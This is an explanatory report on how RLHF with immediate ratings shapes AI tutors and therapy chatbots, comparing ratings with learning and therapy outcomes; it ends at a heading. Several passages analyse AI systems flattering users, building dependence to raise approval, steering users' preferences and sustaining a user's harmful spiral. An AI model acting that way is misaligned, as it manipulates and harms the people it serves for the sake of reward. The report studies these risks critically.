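# Training AI to help people change over time: tutoring, coaching and therapy under immediate feedback

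## Why training on immediate reactions misses slow benefits

Tutoring, health coaching and psychotherapy all aim to change what a person will later know, do or judge, and much of the work is unwelcome at the time. A tutor withholds the answer to an algebra problem and asks what the pupil has tried. A therapist treating a fear of dogs asks a client who has avoided them for years to spend ten minutes in a room with one. The pupil and the client would probably give low ratings if asked at that moment, but may well give high ones a few months later, when the pupil can do the algebra and the client can walk through a park.

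Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also tutor, coach and counsel people, and developers shape them largely with early scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, people rate a model's replies or pick the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that this treats momentary preference as a proxy, or easily measured stand-in, for later benefit. The proxy is probably good enough for an assistant that books flights, but it looks worse for a tutor. They cite research in which people who relied on AI to get past a gap in their skills came away with a false sense of competence. They do not blame training alone for such effects, and note that carefully designed AI tutors can support learning.

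Education researchers call the tutor's side of this problem the assistance dilemma. With too little help the student gets stuck, and with too much the tutor does the work and the student learns nothing. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons why language models help too much. The text they first learn from contains a lot of questions followed by answers, and RLHF then scores single replies for immediate helpfulness, so asking a question whose value shows only several turns later lowers the model's score. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sixth-grader stuck on a math problem. A tutor who expects the conversation to continue can probe, hint and encourage another try, but a tutor who expects no further turn may as well give the solution. Training that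 scores one reply at a time always puts the model in the second tutor's position.

The support for therapy is thinner and comes more from argument than experiment. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that preference labels from a single session favor responses that immediately repair a bad mood, such as agreement, validation of the user's account, and face-saving language. The therapist's request about the dog does none of these things. Sometimes it helps to stop the conversation. The paper cites a press account of a user whose late-night speculation with a chatbot grew over days into an all-consuming story, while the user slept and ate less and less. The chatbot kept the conversation coherent and rewarding throughout.

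### Reward, horizon and discount factor

Two terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores, help explain exactly what goes wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines them in the standard way. The *reward* is a number that arrives after an action. The *policy* is the rule that turns everything that has happened so far into probabilities for the next action; for a chatbot, it turns the conversation so far into the next message. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

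How much reward an action collects depends on how far ahead one counts. The *horizon* is how far ahead the rewards reach that can count toward an action: one turn, one session, a whole course. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much weight a reward loses with each step of delay. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so forth, the quantity to maximize is

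r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value. With γ at 1, it counts in full. With γ at 0, each action gets credit only for its own reward, which is called *myopic training*. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that a discount factor of 0 is equivalent to a horizon of one step.

Leike and colleagues point out that a myopically trained system has no incentive to do something that is bad in the short term for the sake of a long-term benefit. Withholding an answer is a clear example. They add that under myopic training, whoever gives the scores has to work out which early moves deserve credit for a later success. A teacher might be able to do this, but a twelve-year-old rating a chatbot's last message is poorly placed to do so.

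A chatbot trained on immediate reactions can still be patient. Farquhar and colleagues observe that models trained to predict one word-fragment at a time nonetheless write coherent paragraphs, so a model trained on short-term goals can still behave in ways that serve longer-term ones. A model trained on enough transcripts of good tutoring may therefore tutor patiently. But if pupils then give its patient turns low scores, training on those scores works against the patience it learned from the transcripts.

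The meaning of "myopic" also depends on how long a step is. Farquhar and colleagues end a step whenever a reward arrives or the environment responds in a way the policy could react to, so every reply from a student ends a step. A designer can instead treat a whole tutoring session as one step, with every turn sharing in the session's score and no credit for anything that happens after the student logs off. Such training can reward a turn for its effects later in the session, but it is still myopic about later sessions.

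Macina and colleagues found the algebra tutor's difficulty at the scale of a whole problem rather than a single turn. They trained tutor models in dialogs of up to 22 turns about one math problem, with another language model playing the student. They gave the reward only at the end, based on how much better the student then did on a similar problem, and did not tell the tutor which teaching moves to use. During training, the tutor more than doubled how often it pressed the student to justify a step, which can help before the dialog ends. It also stopped gradually withdrawing support, for example by setting the student independent work. Their explanation is that the benefit of withdrawing support falls beyond a dialog about one problem, so the reward could not reflect it.

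Even within the horizon, a discount factor below 1 makes faster solutions worth more. Nam and colleagues give +1 if the student solves the problem within 20 turns and −1 if not, then discount by turn. With a factor of 0.95, for example, a solution at turn 3 is worth 0.86 and one at turn 12 is worth 0.54, even if the slower student understood more.

### Four strategies and two ratings

The obvious remedy is to train on feedback from a longer period. The invented ratings below illustrate the benefits and drawbacks. Suppose a tutor can follow one of four strategies, and the student rates the tutor twice, once immediately and once at the end of term.

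| Strategy | Rating now | Rating later | Total with γ = 0 | Total with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter the student | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Tell the answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Ask a guiding question | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Foster reliance on the tutor | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With a discount factor of 0, only the first rating counts. Flattery scores highest, telling comes close behind, and the two slow strategies, asking a guiding question and fostering reliance, come last. With a factor of 1, the order reverses. The guiding question now beats telling, as a teacher would hope, but fostering reliance beats both. A student who has come to feel unable to work without the tutor may rate it very highly.

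In this example, no value of γ gives the guiding question the highest total. Flattery has the highest total up to about 0.71, and reliance has it from there on. The guiding question catches up with flattery only at 0.8, where reliance is already ahead of both. This depends partly on the numbers chosen. If the question's first rating were 0.7 instead of 0.6, it would have the highest total for every γ between 0.6 and 1. But a developer does not know the numbers in advance, and they will differ from one student to the next. To tune γ until good teaching has the highest total, the developer would already have to know which strategy is good teaching.

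The reliance row is plausible in theory. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser whose only reward is the user's approval in each round. In each round the adviser either gives the most helpful answer or sends a slightly less useful message that builds dependence. Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and so approve of it more. In his numerical example, a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 immediately and, when the user starts out fully independent, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. If the relationship has no end date, such a message raises total discounted approval once the discount factor passes about 0.91. With a discount factor of 0.95 and sessions of 15 rounds, the 14 rounds after an opening message of this kind add about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. In sessions of 16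 rounds, the later rounds add about 0.102. The best policy therefore never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions, even though the reward is the same.

The result describes the best possible policy in a deliberately simple model and depends on the assumption that reliance raises approval, so a real chatbot would not switch at the sixteenth message. The underlying tradeoff still applies, because the guiding question also gives up a little approval now for a steady gain later.

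The length of the training horizon therefore can't separate helpful slow influence from harmful slow influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that if a way of influencing someone needs a certain number of steps, training with a shorter horizon cannot find it. Their examples include both teaching a complex concept and manipulating preferences. (Manipulation here means, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment.) A short horizon is useful against manipulation. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that gradually steers its users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, because satisfied users report higher scores. If each of its actions were scored separately, the assistant could still have that effect, but training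 would no longer favor it. Scoring actions separately would also remove the reward for a tutor's slow explanation of fractions.

Shortening the training horizon doesn't remove manipulation that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery, which takes only one message. Farquhar and colleagues say that their own method, which trains myopically, does not stop models from telling users what they want to hear. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which a short horizon makes worse because training counts the immediate click but not the later loss of trust. In the invented ratings, flattery's 0.3 at the end of term reflects this kind of delayed harm, and only a longer horizon takes it into account.

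Denton and colleagues recount that early recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, were built to maximize clicks, views and likes. When engineers saw that these measures diverged from what users wanted over time, they turned to "long-term value". In practice that mostly meant retention and sustained engagement, which covered a longer period but were still proxies. Optimizing for them often did nothing about harms such as addiction and sometimes made them worse. Retention can mislead in tutoring too, because a student who cannot manage without the tutor also keeps coming back.

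Forbidding all influence would leave little to train these systems to do. Carroll and colleagues cite educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems whose main selling point may be their influence on users. Someone who hires a math tutor, for example, wants the tutor to change how they think about fractions. Training therefore has to reward help whose benefits come late without rewarding manipulation, whether the manipulation works immediately or later. In the invented example, the guiding question and fostered reliance differ in what the student can do alone at the end of term, which neither rating measures.

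There are five main answers. The simplest keeps the person's own rating as the reward, on the view that students and clients can tell good help from bad. The second has experts score each move by how useful it looks for the future, without waiting to see what it leads to. The third uses no scores and trains the model to reproduce what expert tutors, coaches and therapists have said and done. The fourth bases the reward on a measured result, such as a test the student takes without help or a symptom scale the client fills in weeks later. The fifth holds the AI to the professions' rules against undue influence, whatever its reward. Undue influence is the misuse of trust or dependence to sway another person's decisions.

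## The student as judge: ratings and what students learn

The simplest of the five answers keeps the student's own rating as the reward, and there is a good case for it. The student is the one trying to learn, and when an adult calls a lesson useful, there is some reason to believe them over whoever designed the training. Ratings also let the developer avoid deciding what good teaching is. Rewarding a tutor for asking guiding questions means taking a side in an old dispute among teachers. A developer who trains on ratings can leave that choice to the students, one of whom may want to understand fractions while another just wants to pass a test on Friday.

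Ratings are also easier to collect than test results. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on tests modeled on the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance exam, but each test had 27 questions and took over 40 minutes. Outside experiments, most students never take a test at all. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 359 high-school students on a Dutch tutoring platform. With the platform's standard instructions to the model, students went on to a practice exercise after only 19.6 percent of conversations. The remaining conversations produced no exercise result that could be used to reward the model, whereas a student can press a thumbs-up button after any conversation.

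A tutor can't teach students who ignore it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report a two-year randomized trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice site Khan Academy. They ran the trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools and set Khanmigo to coach rather than give answers. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores spread), about what Khan Academy achieves without the AI. Low use doesn't prove that students disliked the tutor.

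Students do sometimes get frustrated with an AI tutor, but in one trial this did not ruin the result. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms where human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. One tutor recalled that students often got frustrated and lost interest in a question, so the tutor had to override the model. Students who had a supervised LearnLM session were still 5.5 percentage points more likely to apply what they had learned to a new topic than students with a human tutor. The uncertainty interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no difference, and the tutors' overrides may have helped.

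### Performance now and learning later

Training on ratings works only if students can tell how much they are learning, and psychologists have good reason to doubt that they can, at least at the time. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on this problem. It uses "performance" for what a student can do during practice, while the material is fresh and the hints are on the screen, and "learning" for the lasting change that lets the student still do it later. A student who rates a session as it ends can judge only by performance.

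Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had some students read a short passage in four successive periods. Others read it in one period and spent the other three writing down whatever they could remember, without seeing the passage again. Five minutes later, the readers recalled 83 percent of the passage's ideas and those who had tested themselves recalled 71 percent. After a week, the readers recalled 40 percent and the self-testers 61 percent, even though the readers had been more confident before the week began about how much they would remember.

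Robert Bjork calls self-testing and similar practices *desirable difficulties*. They slow learners down or cause more errors during practice, but they improve retention. Spacing out practice is another example. A pupil who practices long division for ten minutes on each of six days will usually remember more of it a month later than one who does the whole hour on Monday, even though the second pupil is faster on Monday evening. Students also tend to remember an answer better when they generate it than when they read it.

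Bjork explains this by distinguishing how easily a memory comes to mind now from how well it is stored. Recalling something adds a lot to storage when it takes a struggle, but little when it comes easily. Learners can't observe storage, so they judge by ease. Rereading a page makes it familiar, which they can easily mistake for knowing what is on it. A student who tries to recall the page and fails to remember half of it understandably feels that the method isn't working.

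However, a difficulty is desirable only if the learner can get past it. A pupil who doesn't know what a fraction is will learn nothing from spending ten minutes trying to divide one. So a low rating isn't evidence of good teaching either, because it could come from a useful struggle or a hopeless one.

### Felt and measured learning in classrooms

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, compared students' ratings of their learning with their test scores in an introductory physics course at Harvard. They randomly split the students for one class. Half heard a polished lecture, and half had an active class, where they tried the lecture's problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped for the next class, which covered a different topic. After each class, the students took a multiple-choice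 test and rated their learning. They scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active class but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower, so training a tutor on those ratings would have taught it to lecture.

Results from other classrooms are less consistent. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomized crossover trial with similar questions about enjoyment, perceived learning and the instructor's effectiveness, but its students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that people who already have a degree may be better judges of their own learning. In *Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format*, hospital residents perceived no difference in knowledge gained on any single topic but scored 11 percentage points higher after the active sessions, though this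 figure is rough because only four or five residents took the test after some of the lectures. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomized tutorial groups in a statistics-heavy course and found more knowledge and confidence after the active workshop, but no improvement in satisfaction. A survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* is consistent with the Harvard result. In classrooms with a lot of group activity, 67.5 percent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classrooms with little.

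Students' bias against effortful teaching seems to vary in size, and even reverse, depending on the students and the subject. A developer training on their ratings therefore probably can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount, and nobody has worked out the correction for each case.

End-of-course ratings cover a longer period, but they can still be higher for professors whose students do worse later. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives every section of a course the same exam. Professors got better ratings when their students did well in the introductory course, but worse ratings when their students did well in the following courses. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, also used random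 assignment, at Bocconi University in Milan. They found the same negative relationship with later results, and found that ratings also varied with the weather.

In *Meta-Analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) pooled studies of courses with many sections, different teachers and a common exam to test whether better-rated sections scored higher. Earlier reviews had found that they did, and the best known, by Peter Cohen in 1981, reported a correlation of 0.43. Uttl and colleagues attributed this to small studies with large correlations. The large studies showed little or no correlation, and the updated analysis found no significant relationship between ratings and exam scores.

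If ratings and results are linearly related with correlation *r*, a teacher whose ratings are *z* standard deviations above average should have results about *r* × *z* standard deviations above average. Choosing a teacher two standard deviations up in the ratings therefore gains 0.86 standard deviations in results with Cohen's correlation of 0.43, but only 0.2 with a correlation of 0.1. If the correlation is negative, as Carrell and West and Braga and colleagues found for later courses, choosing by ratings gives worse results than choosing at random. These figures all describe professors, who presumably care about more than their ratings. A model trained on ratings is optimized without those other concerns, and may end up further from ordinary teaching than any professor in the data.

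### When the tutor is an AI

The best-known trial of an AI tutor took place at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues described it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

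The classes differed in how they practiced. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in an ordinary chat window with a short instruction to act as a tutor. A third set had GPT-4 with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not answers. The table puts scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Its figures for the AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

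| Help during practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score | What students believed about the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 | (comparison group) |
| Ordinary chat | 42 | 27 | They had done no worse than without AI |
| Hints, no answers | 65 | 32 | They had done better than without AI |

The ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. Hints more than doubled practice scores but did not change exam scores. Students did not notice the loss from the ordinary chat or the lack of gain from the hints. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where three of the researchers work, which counts somewhat against the idea that stronger learners are reliable judges.

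Students in the chat group mostly asked for the answer. When the researchers did the same, ten times for each practice problem, the chat was right only 51 percent of the time. Bastani and colleagues' analysis suggests that the problem was mainly that students used the chat as a crutch, not that they learned its mistakes. Newer models get far more school mathematics right, so students see fewer errors but are more tempted to rely on the chat.

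The students' beliefs would still have favored the tutor that gave hints over the ordinary chat, which matches the order of the exam results. A developer choosing between these two versions might therefore have chosen correctly by asking students, but a school deciding whether to use either of them would have been misled. The trial is also limited because the exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured what students could do alone that day, not what they retained.

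Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found much the same split in later randomized experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which tested 1,222 people on mathematical reasoning and reading. AI help improved people's immediate results, but once it was removed they performed worse and gave up sooner. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, a 2026 comparison without full randomization, trainee teachers who prepared with AI ended up with a better attitude to learning but designed worse lessons than those who prepared by reading.

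The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about two-thirds of those did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They also enjoyed the work more, so in this experiment rewarding enjoyment would also have rewarded learning.

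When Contractor and Reyes asked students about the AI's effect on their test scores, those who had been allowed to use it were close to correct on average, while those without access overestimated how much it would have helped them. The kinds of students who gained more also believed they had gained more. But an average can be accurate when most of the individual guesses are not, and training on ratings uses the individual ones. Test gains lasted the week for students who had the AI explain concepts, while those who had it do the writing produced better essays that day but lost the whole improvement by the next session.

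The Turkish pupils worked on problems whose answers they could copy. The undergraduates had to read about something new, and AI shifted their time from drafting toward reading and searching. Either difference could explain the results, as could age. It seems safe to say that students who like a tutor also learn from it in some settings but not in others, and that ratings alone don't show which setting one is in.

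Most research on AI tutors can't show whether students' ratings match what they learn, because it doesn't measure learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) coded 88 studies. Ten measured what human students had learned, and one of those ten measured whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the others had no reason to measure learning because they studied components such as simulated students. But studies of real courses often rely on student satisfaction. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, all the pharmacy students who responded in certain courses agreed that the tutor had improved their understanding. Grades also rose, but the only comparison was with earlier classes.

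### Immediate success is not much better

A developer might ignore opinions and reward something objective, such as whether the student gets the next few problems right. The experiment in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of how far that signal can be trusted. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent one class period on a math practice platform in March 2026 and took a short test about a week later. The platform randomly gave half of them an AI tutor that guided them through mistakes and showed the rest a worked solution. Separately, it required half of the students to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

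As expected, the three-in-a-row rule improved practice results among students without the AI. They completed 4.6 more questions on the first exercise and got 1.2 more right, and the share who reached three in a row rose by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, the rule had made no detectable difference. Some of the extra successes probably came from luck or from seeing many similar questions in a short time. If a tutor had been rewarded for each streak, its developers would have seen a large improvement without any detectable gain in what students learned.

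The AI tutor would have scored worse under a reward for speed or volume, because students who had it worked more slowly and got through fewer questions. After a mistake, those under the three-in-a-row rule were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, but they took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer. Results from the delayed test suggest that the extra time may have helped. Under the rule, 40.2 percent of students with the AI answered the question on the first exercise correctly, against 37.0 percent without it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and the test had only four questions. But the 3.2-point gap is close to the effect of practice itself. Without the AI or the rule, students did 4.3 points better on the first exercise they had practiced than on the equivalent one they had not.

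A thumbs-up is a flawed measure of learning only partly because it records a feeling. A correct answer during a tutoring session is a fact, but it can also be a poor guide to what the student will know next week.

### Which questions, asked when

Students' answers can still be useful, depending on what they are asked and how long after studying. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) had people study pairs of words and predict which ones they would later remember. Predictions made right after studying a pair had a correlation of about 0.38 with later recall. When the researchers waited a while and then showed only the first word of the pair, the correlation was about 0.90. To answer the delayed question, people have to try to recall the second word, so they report the result of a small test rather than a sense of familiarity.

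For a tutor, this suggests showing the student a fraction problem the next day, with the solution hidden, and asking "Could you do this now?" This is also a better question than "Was this session helpful?" because students can't see how they would have done without the session. This may be why the Turkish students misjudged the AI's effect even though they had just sat an exam. They knew roughly how the exam had gone, but not how it would have gone if they had studied with a textbook.

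Pupils' answers to questions about what happened in the lesson can also help predict how much a teacher's classes learn. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, asked American schoolchildren dozens of questions about their classes and compared the answers with the test gains of other classes taught by the same teacher. Its 2010 report, *Learning about Teaching*, found that questions about whether the class stayed busy and didn't waste time, and whether pupils learned to correct their mistakes, were among the most predictive. Questions about preparing for the state test were among the least. Children can tell whether someone made them correct their mistakes, even if they don't know how much they have learned that year. The teachers were not being trained on these answers, though, as an AI tutor might be.

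Immediate ratings are still useful because students can tell when they are lost, bored, or about to quit, all of which affect learning. In a trial described in AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, a system that chose each student's next practice problem raised scores on a handwritten final exam by 0.15 standard deviations, almost entirely because students spent more time and made more attempts. A developer could therefore set a minimum rating to rule out versions of the tutor that students can't stand, then choose among the rest on other grounds. Where to set that minimum is a matter of judgment, since a tutor that assigns spaced practice will probably never be as popular as one that doesn't.

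Even when the question is asked late, a student's answer may not reveal that she relies on the tutor. If she has had it at hand all year, she may sincerely report that she can do fractions, because she can do them with its help. The question has to ask whether she can do them alone, and she has to have tried that before she answers.

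## The client as judge: session ratings and discomfort in psychotherapy

A school can check a student's opinion of a lesson against a test, but a therapist has less to check a client's opinion against. People usually come to therapy feeling anxious or miserable, and the therapist largely relies on them to report whether they still do. The case for letting the person judge is therefore stronger in therapy than in teaching. But clients who rate each session as it ends may be doing so at the worst point of a treatment that works.

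### Exposure and rupture repair

Exposure is a standard treatment for fears. A woman who is afraid of dogs crosses the road when she sees one and feels better at once, so she never learns what would have happened if she had kept walking. *Virtual realities, real recoveries* describes the idea behind exposure as common to several schools of therapy: avoidance keeps symptoms going, and therapy gives people a setting to face what they avoid.

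The therapist begins by explaining this, so that the client knows why she will be doing something unpleasant. Together they list situations from the mildest (a photograph of a dog) to the worst (a loose dog in a park), and the client predicts what will happen in each. She starts with one she can manage and stays in it without her usual escapes, such as standing behind the therapist. She will often be frightened, and the treatment depends on her staying anyway. Afterwards she compares what happened with her prediction. She repeats the step, at home as well as in sessions, before moving up the list.

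Clients in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), confront the memory they have been avoiding by repeatedly retelling the traumatic event. They also return to places they have been avoiding. Veterans interviewed for *Veterans' experiences of somatic experiencing and prolonged exposure therapies* described ups and downs that settled only toward the end. One found it hard at first to leave the house or even attend the sessions, but gradually grew more comfortable. *Feasibility and Efficacy of Prolonged Exposure for PTSD* reports a similar course among veterans who also had a psychotic disorder. They worried at the start about coping with the distress, but it typically eased during treatment, and seven of the nine no longer had a PTSD diagnosis at follow-up.

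A rupture is a breakdown in the working relationship between client and therapist. It can be open, as when a client calls the exercises pointless, or quiet, as when he starts agreeing with everything in one-word answers. To repair it, the therapist stops the planned work and says, tentatively, what she has noticed. She asks what is wrong and listens to the complaint without defending herself. If she has been pressing him to do homework he never agreed to, she admits it, and they change the plan or work out why to keep it. Sometimes they also consider whether the same thing happens in his other relationships, since a client who goes silent when his therapist annoys him may do the same with his wife.

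The conversation is awkward, and at every point it would be easier to apologize quickly and change the subject. If the client had a thumbs-down button, he might well press it when the therapist says he seems annoyed with her, but he may feel differently by the end of the hour. The post-session questionnaire described in *Assessing the patient's affective perception of their psychotherapist* allows for this change. Clients first report whether there was any tension or disagreement. Those who say yes then rate how strong it got, how far they and the therapist addressed it, and how far they had resolved it by the end.

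### Discomfort and deterioration

Distress alone doesn't show that therapy is working, because some clients deteriorate, and in a bad week they can look just like clients who are halfway through a useful exposure. *Sudden losses and sudden gains during a DBT-PTSD treatment* therefore separates sudden worsening during treatment from worsening between its start and its end. It cites a trial in which 5 percent of treated patients ended with more severe PTSD symptoms, compared with 25 percent of people on a waiting list, so some people who get worse in therapy would probably have gotten worse without it. In a later trial, 3.6 to 15 percent of patients, depending on the treatment, ended at least seven points higher on a PTSD interview. That trial did not report how many patients got worse partway through and then recovered, although session-by-session ratings are most likely to be misleading for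 these patients.

Clinicians can't tell from one session which kind of distress a client is having, so they watch how she does over several. They look at whether the same exposure frightens her less the third time, and whether she is doing more between sessions or has started drinking to get through them. If she is still worse than at the start after several weeks, the plan probably needs to change. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, a case study of one client, tracked the therapeutic relationship, any ruptures in it and the value of each session. It used ratings from the client, the therapist and outside observers because any single rater might be biased.

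Worsening during treatment often passes. *Feasibility of trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy for patients with PTSD and psychosis* describes three patients who became more anxious and restless during treatment and then improved. It cites an earlier finding that such flare-ups are fairly common and unrelated to poor results or dropping out. In *Intensive prolonged exposure therapy for chronic PTSD patients following multiple trauma*, nobody dropped out of the intensive phase, although one patient needed a hospital stay to prevent suicide. At one of the later assessments, about one participant in twenty reported clearly worse symptoms than at the start.

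Other patients find the distress too much. *Trauma‐focused imaginal exposure for auditory hallucinations* reports on people who heard voices and began facing traumatic memories early in a brief therapy. More than a quarter dropped out, citing distress and symptoms they could not tolerate. A quarter of those who finished had severe distress they felt unable to manage. *Evidence-based treatment for adult women with child abuse-related Complex PTSD* found two trials that directly compared treatments with and without exposure. On average, 40 percent of women dropped out of the treatments with exposure, compared with 18 percent for those without it.

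The people who finished the therapy for voices were highly satisfied with it. If a developer waits for final ratings to avoid penalizing early discomfort, those ratings will come mainly from people who finished. An AI counselor that drives away a quarter of its clients could still get an excellent overall rating, unless the developer also assigns a score for clients who never came back.

### What session ratings measure

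Therapists often use the Session Rating Scale, on which the client marks four 10-centimeter lines to rate the relationship with the therapist, agreement on goals, agreement on the method, and the session overall. According to *Racial Imposter Syndrome and Music Performance Anxiety*, the scale is short because therapists resisted longer ones. Mary, the client in that case study, gave eight out of ten on every line in her first session. In *Impact of an Online Discussion Forum on Self-Guided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, researchers reworded the scale so that people could rate an internet program instead of a therapist.

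The scale is fairer to exposure than a button labeled "I feel better" would be. A client who dreads the dog can still believe that facing it is the right method, and honestly rate the method highly. A therapist who explains the reasoning behind exposure well may get high ratings even for frightening sessions.

However, clients tend to rate almost everything highly. *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures* notes that clients' scores on questionnaires about the therapeutic relationship often cluster near the maximum early in therapy, perhaps because many clients quickly come to like their therapist. *Digital Mental Health and Neurodevelopmental Services* describes six cases, rated on a different scale, in which the average overall rating was 92.7 out of 100 and two clients consistently gave 100.

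Uniformly high ratings matter more for training than for therapy. Reinforcement learning compares outcomes, so if ten sessions all score 100, the ratings give no basis for favoring one over another. The model then learns only from the few sessions that clients mark down, and some of those will have included an exposure exercise or a difficult conversation about the therapeutic relationship.

The Session Evaluation Questionnaire draws finer distinctions by having the client rate the session on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives. The pairs for *depth* include shallow–deep and worthless–valuable, and those for *smoothness* include rough–smooth and tense–relaxed (*The Role of Subjective Well‐Being in Therapist Responsiveness and Session Evaluation*). Depth is about the session's value and impact, while smoothness is about its ease and comfort (*Therapist's Assessment of Their Patient's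 Session‐Level Emotional Processes*). *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that depth and smoothness were also separate factors in the German version.

Keeping depth and smoothness ratings separate would help a developer. Suppose a client rates an exposure session 6.5 for depth and 2.5 for smoothness, and a pleasant chat 3.5 for depth and 6.5 for smoothness. Averaging the two ratings favors the chat, 5.0 to 4.5, while rewarding depth alone favors the exposure session. But a depth rating is still the client's impression that day. She might find a session full of striking interpretations of her childhood very deep and be just as afraid of dogs afterward.

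### What the ratings predict

Client ratings are somewhat related to outcomes. The ceiling-effects paper puts the overall relationship between working alliance (the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and methods) and outcome at about 0.30, based on several meta-analyses. If this is an ordinary correlation, a client two standard deviations above average on alliance should be about 0.6 standard deviations above average on outcome, and alliance is a better guide than student ratings were in the larger studies of professors.

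A correlation of 0.30 leaves about 91 percent of the variation in outcomes unexplained, and it doesn't show that raising the score would improve the outcome. Clients who start feeling better early may rate the therapist more highly as a result, and people who find it easy to trust others may do well with almost any therapist. An AI trained to raise the score would learn whatever raises it most easily, which could have nothing to do with why good alliances usually go with good results.

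Some therapists collect ratings throughout treatment and adjust their work in response, a practice called routine outcome monitoring. *The first session is the one that counts* used the Session Rating Scale alongside the Outcome Rating Scale, which has four similar lines on which clients rate their well-being, close relationships, social life and life overall. The combination is sensible because a client can be unhappy with a session while her life is improving, or delighted with her sessions while nothing else changes.

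Evidence that collecting the ratings helps is mixed at best. *The short-term effect on alliance and satisfaction of using patient feedback scales* describes a randomized trial of PCOMS, a system that includes the Session Rating Scale. After six weeks, patients whose therapists used it had no better alliance or satisfaction than patients in ordinary treatment. Results tended to be more favorable among those who used the scales as intended, which the paper cites as a reason for a larger study. Six weeks is short, and the trial mainly examined the therapeutic relationship rather than symptoms.

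Even a successful trial of this kind would provide little evidence about using ratings as a reward for training AI. When a client marks the method line at four, a therapist can ask why. She may learn that the exposure was too hard or that the client had a bad morning, and she can still decide to carry on. A training algorithm given the same four makes whatever the model did in that session less likely.

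### Rewarding a simulated client's mood

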